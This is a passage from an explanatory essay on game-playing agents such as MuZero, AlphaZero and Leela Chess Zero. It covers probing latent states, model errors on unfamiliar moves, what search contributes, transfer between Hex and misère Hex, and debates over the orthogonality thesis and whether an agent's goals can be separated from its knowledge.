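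Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a shift between the states that $h$ produces and those that $g$ produces. This explanation doesn't settle whether the information is lost. By their description, the decoder learns to reconstruct a real screen from its encoding. If the dynamics network represents the same facts in a different code, the decoder would fail even though nothing was missing, just as a reader who had learned that (3, 4) stands for a certain state would not recognise the same state written as (−4, 3).

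### What a test on a board game would need

Nobody appears to have published a test like this for a board game that fits a decoder or probe to an unaltered MuZero after training. Guei and colleagues offer their trained models for download on their project page, *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, but they trained those models with decoders. A researcher could use their code to train a network with the decoder's weight at zero, freeze the network, and then fit a decoder.

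Training a separate decoder for each unrolling depth would show whether information has been lost or is only encoded differently. If a decoder trained on states encoded directly from observations fails on states unrolled five steps, but one trained on five-step states succeeds, the unrolled states still contain the board information.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, offer a template for studying MuZero's latent states, although they tested other agents (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on simple control tasks. They froze each model and trained probes to predict physical quantities such as position and velocity from its latent states. On held-out episodes, they compared the probes' errors with those of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. Position errors were mostly between 0 and 7% of the control's errors, and velocity errors between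 3 and 22%. They measured drift separately, using the $r^2$ between the states the model predicted as it unrolled and the encodings of what really happened. Agents trained on reward could score highly on the tasks even when their unrolled states became inaccurate after only a few steps.

Both measurements are necessary. In one simulation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider kept the encoding exact but added noise to the dynamics. The probes still recovered the state perfectly, while the agent's reward fell. A probe on encodings alone would miss this failure. A low $r^2$ is also ambiguous, because a harmless change in the latent code can lower it too.

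A board game also needs other baselines, including an untrained network. For an unrolled state, a decoder should beat the trivial prediction, which is the board at the start of the unroll with the new moves filled in. In Go, that prediction leaves captured stones on the board, so researchers should score those stones separately. In chess, they could look at castling, where the encoded move gives the king's squares but the rook moves too.

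To find out whether MuZero keeps more than winning requires, the test would also need facts about the board that can't affect the result. In gomoku, the colour of some stones is such a fact. If every possible row of five through a stone already contains other stones of both colours, nobody can complete a row through that point, so it matters only that the point is occupied. Suppose a decoder fitted to an unaltered MuZero recovered the colours of such stones from unrolled states as accurately as those of other stones, and better than from an untrained network. The model would then be preserving the board itself. If the decoder's accuracy fell first on those stones, MuZero would be keeping mainly what bears on the result.

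## Can MuZero's model judge play unlike its own?

In three single-player tasks, He and colleagues found that MuZero's model predicts rewards well for a few steps of the kind of play it trained on, and less well as play departs from that. Decoded boards and screens show what a latent state contains, but planning also requires accurate predictions for actions the agent rarely takes. Search can improve on the agent's usual play only if the model rates a better line above it.

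### Comparing predicted rewards with real ones

The three tasks were Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole; a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, in which it lands a spacecraft; and Breakout. He and colleagues saved each agent's weights at several points in training.

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
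| Steps the model unrolls in training | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Length of the action sequences compared | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Planning horizon in the search test | 16 | 128 | 32 |

The number of Breakout agents is uncertain because the paper's list of settings gives only ten random seeds for that game. The networks for the two simpler tasks are tiny, with latent states of 8 numbers in Cart Pole and 10 in Lunar Lander.

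For a sequence of $h$ actions, the error is the gap between the rewards the environment gives and those the model predicts:

$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\Big|$$

Here $r$ is the real reward, $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and γ is the discount. In Cart Pole the agent earns a point for each step on which the pole stays up. Suppose the pole stays up for the first three of four pushes and falls on the fourth, but the model predicts a point for all four. With the discount of 0.997 that He and colleagues used, the error is $0.997^3$, or about 0.99.

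The model's score on a policy is the absolute value of the average signed difference over the sequences that the policy would produce. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so the test is lenient. It also leaves out the value head, which in ordinary play evaluates the last state of each line that the search explores.

### Where the errors grow

Each model first evaluated the policy that had generated its training data, on states that this policy visits. The errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew as the horizon approached the model's unroll depth in training. Grimm and colleagues proved that minimising a simplified MuZero loss would make the model value equivalent for exactly this policy, but in practice the agents did not fully achieve this.

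The model missed its training target by predicting rewards at the wrong times, because MuZero's loss in tasks like these includes an error for the reward at every step. Value equivalence alone would allow such timing errors as long as the total rewards are correct.

Next, He and colleagues compared every possible action sequence of a fixed length. Cart Pole has two actions, so eight steps give 256 sequences. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them and averaged the errors at each rank. In all three tasks, less likely sequences had larger errors. The trend seemed to become clearer with training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

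Many of the unlikely sequences are ones no sensible player would choose, so errors on them do no harm unless the model overrates them. He and colleagues therefore also tested the models on better policies, by having the model from one point in training evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate on the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models misjudged later policies badly. If an early model doesn't rate a good later policy highly, planning with that model won't lead to the policy, however long the search.

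This was less clear in Breakout. He and colleagues suggest that five steps are too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger and the mismatch between models and policies was more pronounced. But 50 steps is five to ten times the depth the models trained on, so part of the increase in error would occur with any policy.

### Searching without the policy prior

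To find out how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran MCTS with the learned model and with the real environment. They tested each with MuZero's policy prior and with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. They also replaced the value head with random play inside the model, so the results would depend on the model alone.

With the uniform prior, search in the learned model partly worked in Cart Pole after some training, though much less well than search in the real environment, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy prior, search in the learned model beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations, but the gain was far smaller than with the real environment. It never beat the prior alone in Breakout.

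This is a harsher test than MuZero faces in normal use. Random play consists mostly of sequences the agent would not choose, and in Lunar Lander it could run for 128 steps, though the model had trained on sequences of only 10. The complete failures therefore don't show by themselves that an ordinary MuZero would fail without its prior.

The policy prior helps because it favors the actions that the model has been trained most to predict. The policy head learns to predict visit shares, which also determine the actions the agent takes in its training games, so actions with a high prior are common in the training data.

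Suppose an agent can take action A or action B, with priors of 0.95 and 0.05. The model correctly values A at 0.6 but values B at 0.7 instead of its true 0.3. If untried actions start at a value of 0, a 50-simulation search that uses MuZero's formula and begins with A never tries B. With a uniform prior, the search tries B on the fourth simulation and gives it nearly two-thirds of the visits, so the agent plays the worse action.

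He and colleagues checked this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. When the search used the policy prior, its visits stayed closer to the policy head's probabilities, and the model's errors along the simulated lines were smaller. Removing the prior usually hurt search in the learned model more than search in the real environment.

This protection would also have made the search miss B if B had really been worth 0.7. He and colleagues therefore suspect that MuZero's model helps less by finding new plans than by giving the agent a more powerful way to compute values and policies.

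### In Go, more search keeps helping

The Go test by Schrittwieser and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite, since MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero's perfect simulator as search time grew. The longest searches, of roughly 80,000 simulations a move, very probably followed promising lines well beyond the five moves that the model unrolls in training.

The comparison is not fully direct, because the two programs have different networks as well as different models of the game. More importantly, both searches use a policy prior, which keeps MuZero's search on lines that its own policy recommends. The experiment therefore measures whether the model is reliable on those lines.

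On Atari, longer search soon stopped helping MuZero, and it did well even with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the policy head's choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues take this to mean that the policy head had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. In Ms. Pacman, search helped throughout training, but much less than in Go.

### Most of the benefit comes during training

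In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues studied the different uses of search separately. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Ms. Pacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, three control problems and 9 × 9 Go. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%.

| Where the agent uses deep search | Median strength |
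|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead to compute policy targets) | 46.7% |
| To compute policy targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions at test time | 100% |

An agent trained with search kept about nine-tenths of its strength when it played without search. In a separate comparison that left out Go, search at test time added 7.4 percentage points. Search at test time helped strongly only in 9 × 9 Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings a double pendulum upright. The agents trained with between 10 and 50 simulations, and raising the number to 625 at test time left the median score 4.7 points below that of the standard agent.

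A poor model could explain these small gains, so Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator. The median improvement was only about 2 points. In Ms. Pacman, the score more than doubled at 625 simulations, but that game's simulator also reveals information the agent can't see, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again.

### The value head misjudges unfamiliar actions too

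Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy prior and picked the action with the highest value it had found. Scores collapsed with any amount of search, even in the real simulator, where the search used no learned part except the value head. In Sokoban, five simulations try each of the five actions once, yet picking the action with the highest value was much worse than following the policy head.

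They infer that the value head makes larger errors on actions the policy rarely takes. Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes this worse, because that action is often the one whose value is most overestimated. This supports He and colleagues' account of the prior, but it suggests that some of the error comes from the value head rather than the dynamics network.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated He and colleagues' experiments on MuZero. The closest recent work is *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026), which studies two other agents on simulated control tasks. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead with a learned model, while MR.Q learns a similar model only to improve its representations and doesn't search.

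The models in TD-MPC2 and MR.Q were about equally accurate. Search improved TD-MPC2 on nearly all the tasks, but adding the same search to MR.Q consistently made it worse. Chang and colleagues trace the harm to overestimated values. The value function trains on actions from the agent's policy network and tends to overrate the other actions that the search chooses. When they used the lowest estimate from several value functions, search became useful across more than 50 tasks.

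They also show why unguided search can fail with a perfect model. Suppose only one of ten actions at each step leads towards a reward, and any other action makes the reward unreachable. A thousand random sequences have a 63% chance of including the right three-step sequence, but only about a one in ten million chance of including the right ten-step one.

*Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) reports a similar limit in an agent that decides how to split optimisation problems into smaller ones. Planning with the learned model reduced the number of subproblems on auction problems from the test set, but it didn't help on the set meant to test transfer, because the value predictions were inaccurate there. The policy network still made efficient choices on the transfer set.

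### How all of these results can hold

The Go result and the results of He and colleagues concern different lines of play. In Go, the prior keeps MuZero near the play it trained on, where He and colleagues found the smallest errors. The Go model also had far more training: it received a million updates on batches of 2,048 positions, and a thousand specialised chips generated its games. Guei and colleagues add that averaging over many simulations can cancel some of the remaining errors.

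The small gains at test time have a different cause. By the end of training, the policy head has learned most of what the search would recommend, so even a perfect simulator adds little. Go is an exception, probably because new positions keep arising in which the best move depends on exact calculation. He and colleagues found that search clearly beat the policy prior in their tasks, but they measured this throughout training, when the policy head still lags behind the search that supplies its targets.

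None of these experiments had MuZero evaluate strong but unfamiliar play in Go. KataGo searches with the real rules and still misevaluates rings of stones, so a perfect simulator does not protect against a wrong value head. MuZero would probably be at least as vulnerable, since its dynamics network could also be wrong about such positions.

### Limited data or an indifferent objective?

MuZero's objective requires the model to represent only what affects rewards, values or policies. This could explain why a decoder fails to recover some detail of a screen, but not the errors that He and colleagues measured, because their test counts only rewards. So the model can fail to be value equivalent even for the goal it was trained on. A fact may be missing from an unrolled latent state because the goal didn't require it or because the agent had too little suitable experience to learn it.

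The link between errors and unlikely actions suggests that the range of training data matters, though this evidence doesn't come from a controlled test. Unlikely sequences may also be inherently harder to predict. In Cart Pole, a model that always predicts one point per step is right while the agent plays well and wrong only when the pole falls. This difficulty can't fully explain the errors, because early models also misjudged the better policies that came later.

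*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* identifies a flaw in MuZero's value term, but that flaw can't be the cause, because it arises only when transitions are random, and the tasks He and colleagues used had no random transitions.

He and colleagues expect richer training signals, such as reconstructing the screen, to help most when data are scarce. But in Procgen's generated levels, Anand and colleagues found that extra losses of this kind helped more when the training data were more varied. The losses barely improved MuZero's play on new levels when it trained on only 10 levels, but improved it a great deal when it trained on 100 or more. A better objective may therefore do little for a model that has seen only a narrow range of situations.

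## Can what these networks know serve a different goal?

Some of it can, but usually only after more training. An AlphaZero-style network that has learned to win at Hex loses every game when researchers reverse the winning condition. After further training on the reversed game, it plays far better than a network that started from random weights. These results bear on an old claim that an artificial agent's abilities and goals may vary independently.

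### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this claim the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on an island. He allows a few constraints. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

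Applied to a trained game player, the idea covers three claims that need different evidence:

- Possibility: an agent could exist with the same knowledge and a different goal.
- Equal ease: training could produce that agent as easily as it produced the original.
- Replacement: people could change the goal of the agent they already have, and its knowledge would stay usable.

Goal-knowledge separability is about whether a system's goal can be replaced while its knowledge is kept. Bostrom claims only that nearly every pairing of ability and final goal is possible. In a footnote, he warns that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal might not be easy in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence.

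Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, adds a stronger form, in which an intelligent agent with an unusual goal needs no extra complication beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. This is closer to a claim that all goals are equally easy, but it concerns pursuing a goal, and a goal that is easy to pursue may still be hard to instil by training. He also says that neither form has to hold for every agent design. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, would be hard to rebuild into one that cares about making diamonds.

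Possibility is easy to establish for chess. A program with the rules and unlimited computing power could search every line to the end and score the final positions however its programmer chose. Yudkowsky makes the same point with formulas for agents larger than their environments. But nobody could run such a program, and it wouldn't need to learn anything, so it tells us little about trained networks. Experiments on those networks bear on equal ease and replacement.

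### Which parts depend on the goal?

A programmer can adapt AlphaZero's simulator to a different goal by changing only how it scores finished games. The search procedure needs no changes, because it works the same way whatever its values measure.

The two heads are biased toward the old goal because they learned from games in which both sides played to win under the old scoring. It is unclear how well the shared layers would serve a new goal. The old goal shaped them too, through the heads, but they also encode facts that could be useful for many goals, such as which pieces attack which squares.

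Fewer parts of MuZero than of AlphaZero are independent of the original goal. That goal also shaped the dynamics network that replaces the simulator, and the search contains no code that determines who has won.

| Part | What shaped it | What a new goal requires |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's simulator | programmers | new scoring code |
| Search procedure (both programs) | programmers | nothing |
| Value and policy heads (both) | the old goal, directly | new training |
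| AlphaZero's shared layers | the old goal, through the heads | uncertain |
| MuZero's representation network | the old goal, through predicted values and policies | uncertain |
| MuZero's dynamics network | the old goal, and the moves that players with that goal made | new training, probably on many unfamiliar moves |

### From chess to losing chess

In losing chess, each side tries to get rid of all its pieces. Captures are compulsory in the usual version, so a player can force the opponent to take something. The king is an ordinary piece, so there is no checkmate. Suppose we want a fully trained chess AlphaZero to play this game.

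The simulator needs new code for scoring and compulsory captures. This changes the rules as well as the goal, but it takes a programmer very little time. The search procedure can stay the same.

Reversing the sign of the value head's output, so that a chess position worth +0.9 counts as −0.9, would not make it work for losing chess. The head predicts the result when both sides try to win at chess, but in losing chess both sides have a different aim. In the heap game, for example, the player to move wins from a heap of 2 whether taking the last object wins or loses, so reversing the sign would label a won position as lost. In losing chess, the reversed value would steer the program towards positions where its opponent could checkmate it, which would not help it win.

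The policy head does more harm, because it steers the search away from the moves the new game calls for. Suppose the best move gives away the queen, and the policy head gives it a probability of 0.001. Another move, which the network strongly prefers, has an average value of 0.5, and untried moves start at 0. By the search formula, the program first tries giving away the queen after about 44,000 simulations, but a search in training has only 800. Further self-play could correct this, because the program adds random noise to the move probabilities before each search, which can lead it to try unlikely moves.

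The shared layers are likely to be the most useful part. Features that mark possible captures would matter even more in losing chess, where captures are compulsory, and the material count would help once a new head learned to weigh it differently. Features for king safety and mate threats would be useless. The network might also lack features the game needs, such as one that tracks how many captures in a row a player can force on the opponent.

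Whether a new goal can use a feature also depends on where the feature sits in the network. McGrath and colleagues found that Stockfish's threat score becomes harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers. If the network has discarded the score by then, new heads that read only the last layer couldn't recover it, and training would have to change the shared layers as well.

MuZero would have a harder time than AlphaZero. Its training treats the end of a game as a state that never changes, but in losing chess the game goes on after a king is captured. Its self-play games also contain few moves that give away pieces for nothing, which are central to losing chess, and He and colleagues found that MuZero's models were less accurate on actions the agent seldom takes. We therefore expect MuZero to have to relearn much of what moves do, while AlphaZero gets that from its simulator. These predictions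 are based on how the two programs train, and an experiment could prove them wrong.

### Reversing the winning condition in Hex

The closest real test used Hex. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) trained AlphaZero-style networks on many board games and then moved the weights from one game to another. One pair was Hex on an 11 × 11 board and misère Hex, in which the player who connects their two sides loses. The two games have the same board, moves and definition of a connection, and differ only in who wins.

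Each network trained for 20 hours. The researchers then played the transferred network against one trained for 20 hours on the new game, with both using 800 search simulations per move. They did this without retraining the transferred network, after training it for 20 more hours on the new game, and after 20 hours of retraining that began with random weights in the final layers before the two heads. The table gives the transferred network's share of wins.

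| First game | New game | No retraining | After 20 hours | After 20 hours, final layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 11 × 11 | misère Hex | 0% | 98.3% | 93.0% |
| Misère Hex | Hex, 11 × 11 | 0% | 45.3% | 41.0% |
| Hex, 7 × 7 | misère Hex | 0% | 56.7% | 87.3% |
| Hex, 9 × 9 | misère Hex | 0% | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| Hex, 13 × 13 | misère Hex | 0% | 57.3% | 73.3% |
| Hex, 19 × 19 | misère Hex | 0% | 3.3% | 0.7% |

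Without retraining, the transferred networks never won, even though the search used the correct rules of the new game. The search presumably couldn't reach the end of most games, so it relied on value and policy heads that favoured the wrong player. The network trained on 11 × 11 Hex won all its games on a 13 × 13 board without retraining, against an opponent that had trained on that board, so the failure isn't due to a general inability to transfer.

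After retraining, the 11 × 11 Hex network beat the misère specialist in 98.3% of games. Both had trained on misère Hex for the same time, so the weights from ordinary Hex were a much better starting point than random ones. When the researchers reset the final layers, the network still won 93.0% of games, so most of the advantage came from the earlier layers. This is the best direct evidence that layers shaped by one goal can serve its opposite, but it doesn't show which knowledge carried over. The network might have reused features for connections, or something much more basic about processing a Hex board.

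Training first on misère Hex gave no advantage in Hex. The misère network may have learned less that was useful for Hex, or 20 hours of training on ordinary Hex may be enough to make up for a poor start. The network transferred from the 19 × 19 board did much worse than one started from random weights. It had probably learned little, because larger boards allow fewer training updates in the same 20 hours, but whatever it had learned was hard to overcome.

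Each figure seems to come from a single training run, and results can vary greatly between runs. Soemers and colleagues also transferred networks from Diagonal Hex, in which only diagonal links connect cells. The network transferred from the 11 × 11 version of that game to 11 × 11 Hex won 6.3% of games in one set of experiments and 42.3% in another, in which the researchers had equalised the width of the two networks. The networks for these games already had the same number of weights, so the adjustment should have changed nothing, and the gap is probably chance. We shouldn't read much into the difference between 45% and 50%. The results for 9 × 9 and 11 × 11 Hex are more reliable, because all four figures after retraining are above 90%.

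Diagonal Hex has the same stated goal as Hex, which is to connect your two sides, but transferring a network from Diagonal Hex to Hex often hurt performance. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the connection rules may differ too much, or that the value head had learned to expect ties, which are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex. A change in how the game works may therefore make a network's knowledge less useful than a complete reversal of the goal does.

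### Training afresh for new rules

If a different goal is equally easy to learn, the same training method should work as well when the goal changes. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, including Kramnik, trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and nine variants, with the same settings and a million training steps for each. Most of the variants change how pieces may move, for example by banning castling or letting pawns move sideways. One variant changes only the scoring, so that a player who leaves the opponent with no legal move but not in check wins instead of drawing.

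Training worked for every variant. In games at one second per move, White scored 53.0% when stalemate counted as a win and 51.8% in ordinary chess. Tomašev and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the ten programs are about equally strong, but they couldn't measure this because they had no outside opponents for the variants. The study supports the idea that goals very close to that of chess are equally easy to learn. The researchers deliberately chose small changes, so the results provide little evidence about distant goals such as making the game last as long as possible.

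The stalemate variant would also make a good test of replacement. An ordinary chess network would probably play most positions in the variant well, because stalemate seldom matters until the end. But it would misjudge many endings with a king and pawn against a lone king. These are draws in ordinary chess only because of stalemate, so its value head would rate them as about equal even though the side with the pawn is winning in the variant. Because Tomašev and colleagues trained each network from scratch, their study doesn't show how much retraining an ordinary network would need.

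### A value head that can serve several goals

Leela Chess Zero's developers found a way to use one network for a few related goals. In February 2019, according to *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023), they changed the value head's output from a single expected result, as in AlphaZero, to separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

If $W$, $D$ and $L$ are these probabilities and $d$ is how much a draw is worth to the player, on a scale where a win is +1 and a loss is −1, then the value of a position is

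$$v_d = W - L + d\,D$$

Ordinary chess has $d=0$. A player who must win to take first place in a tournament has $d=-1$, since a draw is as bad as a loss. A player who only needs a draw has $d=+1$. The table applies the formula to two positions. The probabilities for position A come from an example in Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), and those for position B are invented.

| | Position A | Position B |
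|---|---|---|
| Win, draw, loss | 39.5%, 32.4%, 28.1% | 15%, 80%, 5% |
| Value in ordinary chess | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Value if the player must win | −0.21 | −0.70 |
| Value if a draw is enough | 0.44 | 0.90 |

A single number gives the two positions almost the same value, and no later calculation can separate them. With three probabilities, a search can choose A when the player must win and B when a draw is enough, without any change to the network's weights. AlphaZero's training games also contained this information, because each ended in a win, a draw or a loss, but averaging those results into a single output discarded it.

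The probabilities, however, describe games in which both sides valued a draw at half a win. If one side starts treating a draw as no better than a loss, it will take more risks, and the true probabilities will change. The formula also can't express a goal that depends on anything other than the result, such as the length of the game.

The policy head doesn't adapt at all. Leela's contempt setting uses the three probabilities to adjust evaluations for a weaker opponent. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler compares it to telling Leela that the opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking for openings that maximise the chance of winning. The setting doesn't have much effect until the search has run for a while, so Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) recommends at least 10,000 positions per search to make sure the chosen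 lines aren't just the policy head's usual ones. This is a milder version of the problem with the queen move in losing chess.

### The argument that knowledge is bound to its goal

Someone who doubts that an agent's goal can be replaced could argue as follows:

1. Training keeps whatever lowers the loss and discards everything else.
2. In AlphaZero and MuZero, the loss depends only on one goal.
3. A different goal needs distinctions that the old one doesn't.
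4. Whatever both goals need, the network stores in a form that suits only the old one.
5. So an agent with a new goal has to learn almost from scratch.

Networks can keep information that is useless for their task, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found in language models, and AlphaZero's layers have plenty of room for it. But training doesn't ensure that such information is kept. In the Atari and Procgen tests, MuZero's unrolled latent states lost screen details needed even to play well at the original goal.

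The loss depends on a single goal, winning, but winning is difficult, and training for it was enough to produce Leela's look-ahead. A player would learn much less from a goal it could achieve by always making the same move. Two agents with equally narrow goals can therefore end up with very different amounts of reusable knowledge, depending on how difficult those goals are.

Whether a new goal needs new distinctions depends on how it relates to the old one. In the heap game, knowing the remainder is enough for a player trying to avoid taking the last object, but not for one trying to prolong the game. Hex and misère Hex need similar distinctions because both depend on which cells are connected. Transfer experiments could turn out differently for a much more distant goal, such as filling the board with symmetrical patterns.

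Some evidence supports the objection that these networks store knowledge in a form that suits only the old goal. The policy and value heads were useless for misère Hex, and some concepts fade in AlphaZero's later layers. But if the objection held for every layer, the layers that Soemers and colleagues kept would have been no better than random ones, and the 93% win rate is strong evidence against that for Hex. The question remains open for MuZero, because they transferred only networks that search with a simulator.

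The conclusion is therefore too strong for AlphaZero-style networks, at least when the new goal is close to the old one. A defender of the argument can fairly point to the zeros in the column without retraining. If the agent needs 20 hours of practice at the new goal before it can use its knowledge, it can't pursue that goal as soon as it is given. Separability comes in degrees, and a natural way to measure it is to compare how much new training the agent needs with how much an agent starting from nothing needs.

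### Why agents with many goals are different

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that capable agents must have a model of their environment, which seems to make the whole argument unnecessary. The theorem covers agents that receive a goal as part of their input and act on it. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

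Let $P$ be the true probability that some action in some state leads to some next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.5$ and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.075 at a depth of 101 and at most 0.0075 at a depth of 10,001. For any failure rate below 100%, the error approaches zero as the depth grows.

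The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. We give the agent a goal that it can meet either by having the door open at most $r$ times in 100 pulls or by having it open more than $r$ times. A competent agent chooses "more than" when $r$ is 50 and "at most" when $r$ is 90. If we vary $r$, the agent switches close to 70, so we can estimate the probability even if the agent has no explicit record of it.

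Richens and colleagues also show that an agent can be perfect at every goal concerning only the next state without knowing the probabilities, and that no procedure can recover them from such an agent's choices. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered an accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average at long ones. The average error shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

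The theorem doesn't apply to AlphaZero or MuZero, because neither takes a goal as input. We can't ask AlphaZero to choose between promoting a pawn and trapping a knight, and every move it plays is chosen to get the best result. Richens and colleagues compare their method to inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour, which fully succeeds only if we observe the agent in several environments. Similarly, to infer the environment, we need to observe the agent pursuing several goals. In the heap game, for example, a perfect player's winning moves reveal the heap's remainder but nothing more about its size.

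Chess also breaks the theorem's assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other, because pawns can't move backwards and captured pieces don't return. But chess is deterministic, so every $P$ is 0 or 1 and the bound on the error is zero. In a deterministic world that met the theorem's assumptions, the rules could be recovered exactly from the behavior of an agent competent at enough goals.

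*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. The method it builds on still infers the environment from how an agent pursues different goals, which a program with one fixed goal doesn't do.

A single-goal agent may still have a good model of its environment, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition for having one. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with a good model may fail their conditions because it plans badly. They also prove only that the policy contains the information, and leave open whether the agent uses it to plan. For separability, the theorem suggests that a network that has learned to pursue many goals must contain knowledge that could serve others. A network with one goal may or may not contain such knowledge,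 and we can find out only through tests like those on Hex.

### Do goals and beliefs come apart at all?

So far we have assumed that an agent's goal is separate from its knowledge. Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, doubts this. She rejects both the view that all highly intelligent agents converge on the same goals and Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality. In her view, much of what is inside an agent is a mixture of values and beliefs, so agents don't divide neatly into values that stay fixed as intelligence grows and beliefs that converge on the truth.

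She argues that a change in beliefs can be offset by a change in values, leaving behaviour the same. Suppose one player thinks the opponent will blunder with probability 1/2. Another thinks the probability is 2/3 but cares only half as much about results that follow a blunder. If a move is worth 4 after a blunder and −1 otherwise, it is worth 1.5 to the first player and 1 to the second. The second player's expected value for every move is two-thirds of the first's, so they always choose the same move, and nobody could tell from their play which beliefs and values each one has.

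Leela will avoid drawish lines if we lower the value of a draw, which changes its goal, or if we raise contempt, which changes its assumption about the opponent. The two changes can be hard to distinguish from the moves alone, but Leela has a separate setting for each. A single value head like AlphaZero's doesn't separate them, because it outputs only one number that combines how likely each result is with how much it counts.

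Taylor puts more weight on the argument that having consistent preferences takes intelligence. Agents with little intelligence tend to have preferences that contradict one another, and exploitation by others pushes intelligent agents towards consistency, so the kind of values an agent has depends partly on its intelligence. She also argues that people state goals in terms of some picture of what exists, and that this picture changes as an agent learns. An agent that wanted paperclips would have to decide what counts as a paperclip once it came to think in terms of particles, and there may be no natural answer.

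Defenders can accept much of this. Yudkowsky's weaker thesis requires only that some possible agent combines high intelligence with a given goal, so finding agents whose goals and beliefs are mixed doesn't refute it. To support the strong form, he imagines aliens who pay people generously for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake should have none either. Taylor replies that this example makes the same exchange of beliefs for values, since it replaces an unusual desire with an unusual belief about aliens. In a comment on her essay, Wei Dai argues that the practical consequences are small, because if intelligent agents don't all end up with the same values, it still matters just as much which values they have.

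AlphaZero fits the defenders' picture fairly well. Its simulator defines winning in terms of the board, and that definition stayed fixed while the program went from random moves to superhuman play. But this is an easy case, since AlphaZero cannot revise what counts as a win. MuZero's search measures success only by what the network predicts from its latent states. When MuZero overrates a move, it may have mispredicted what will happen or how good that outcome is, and its value head outputs the same kind of number in both cases.
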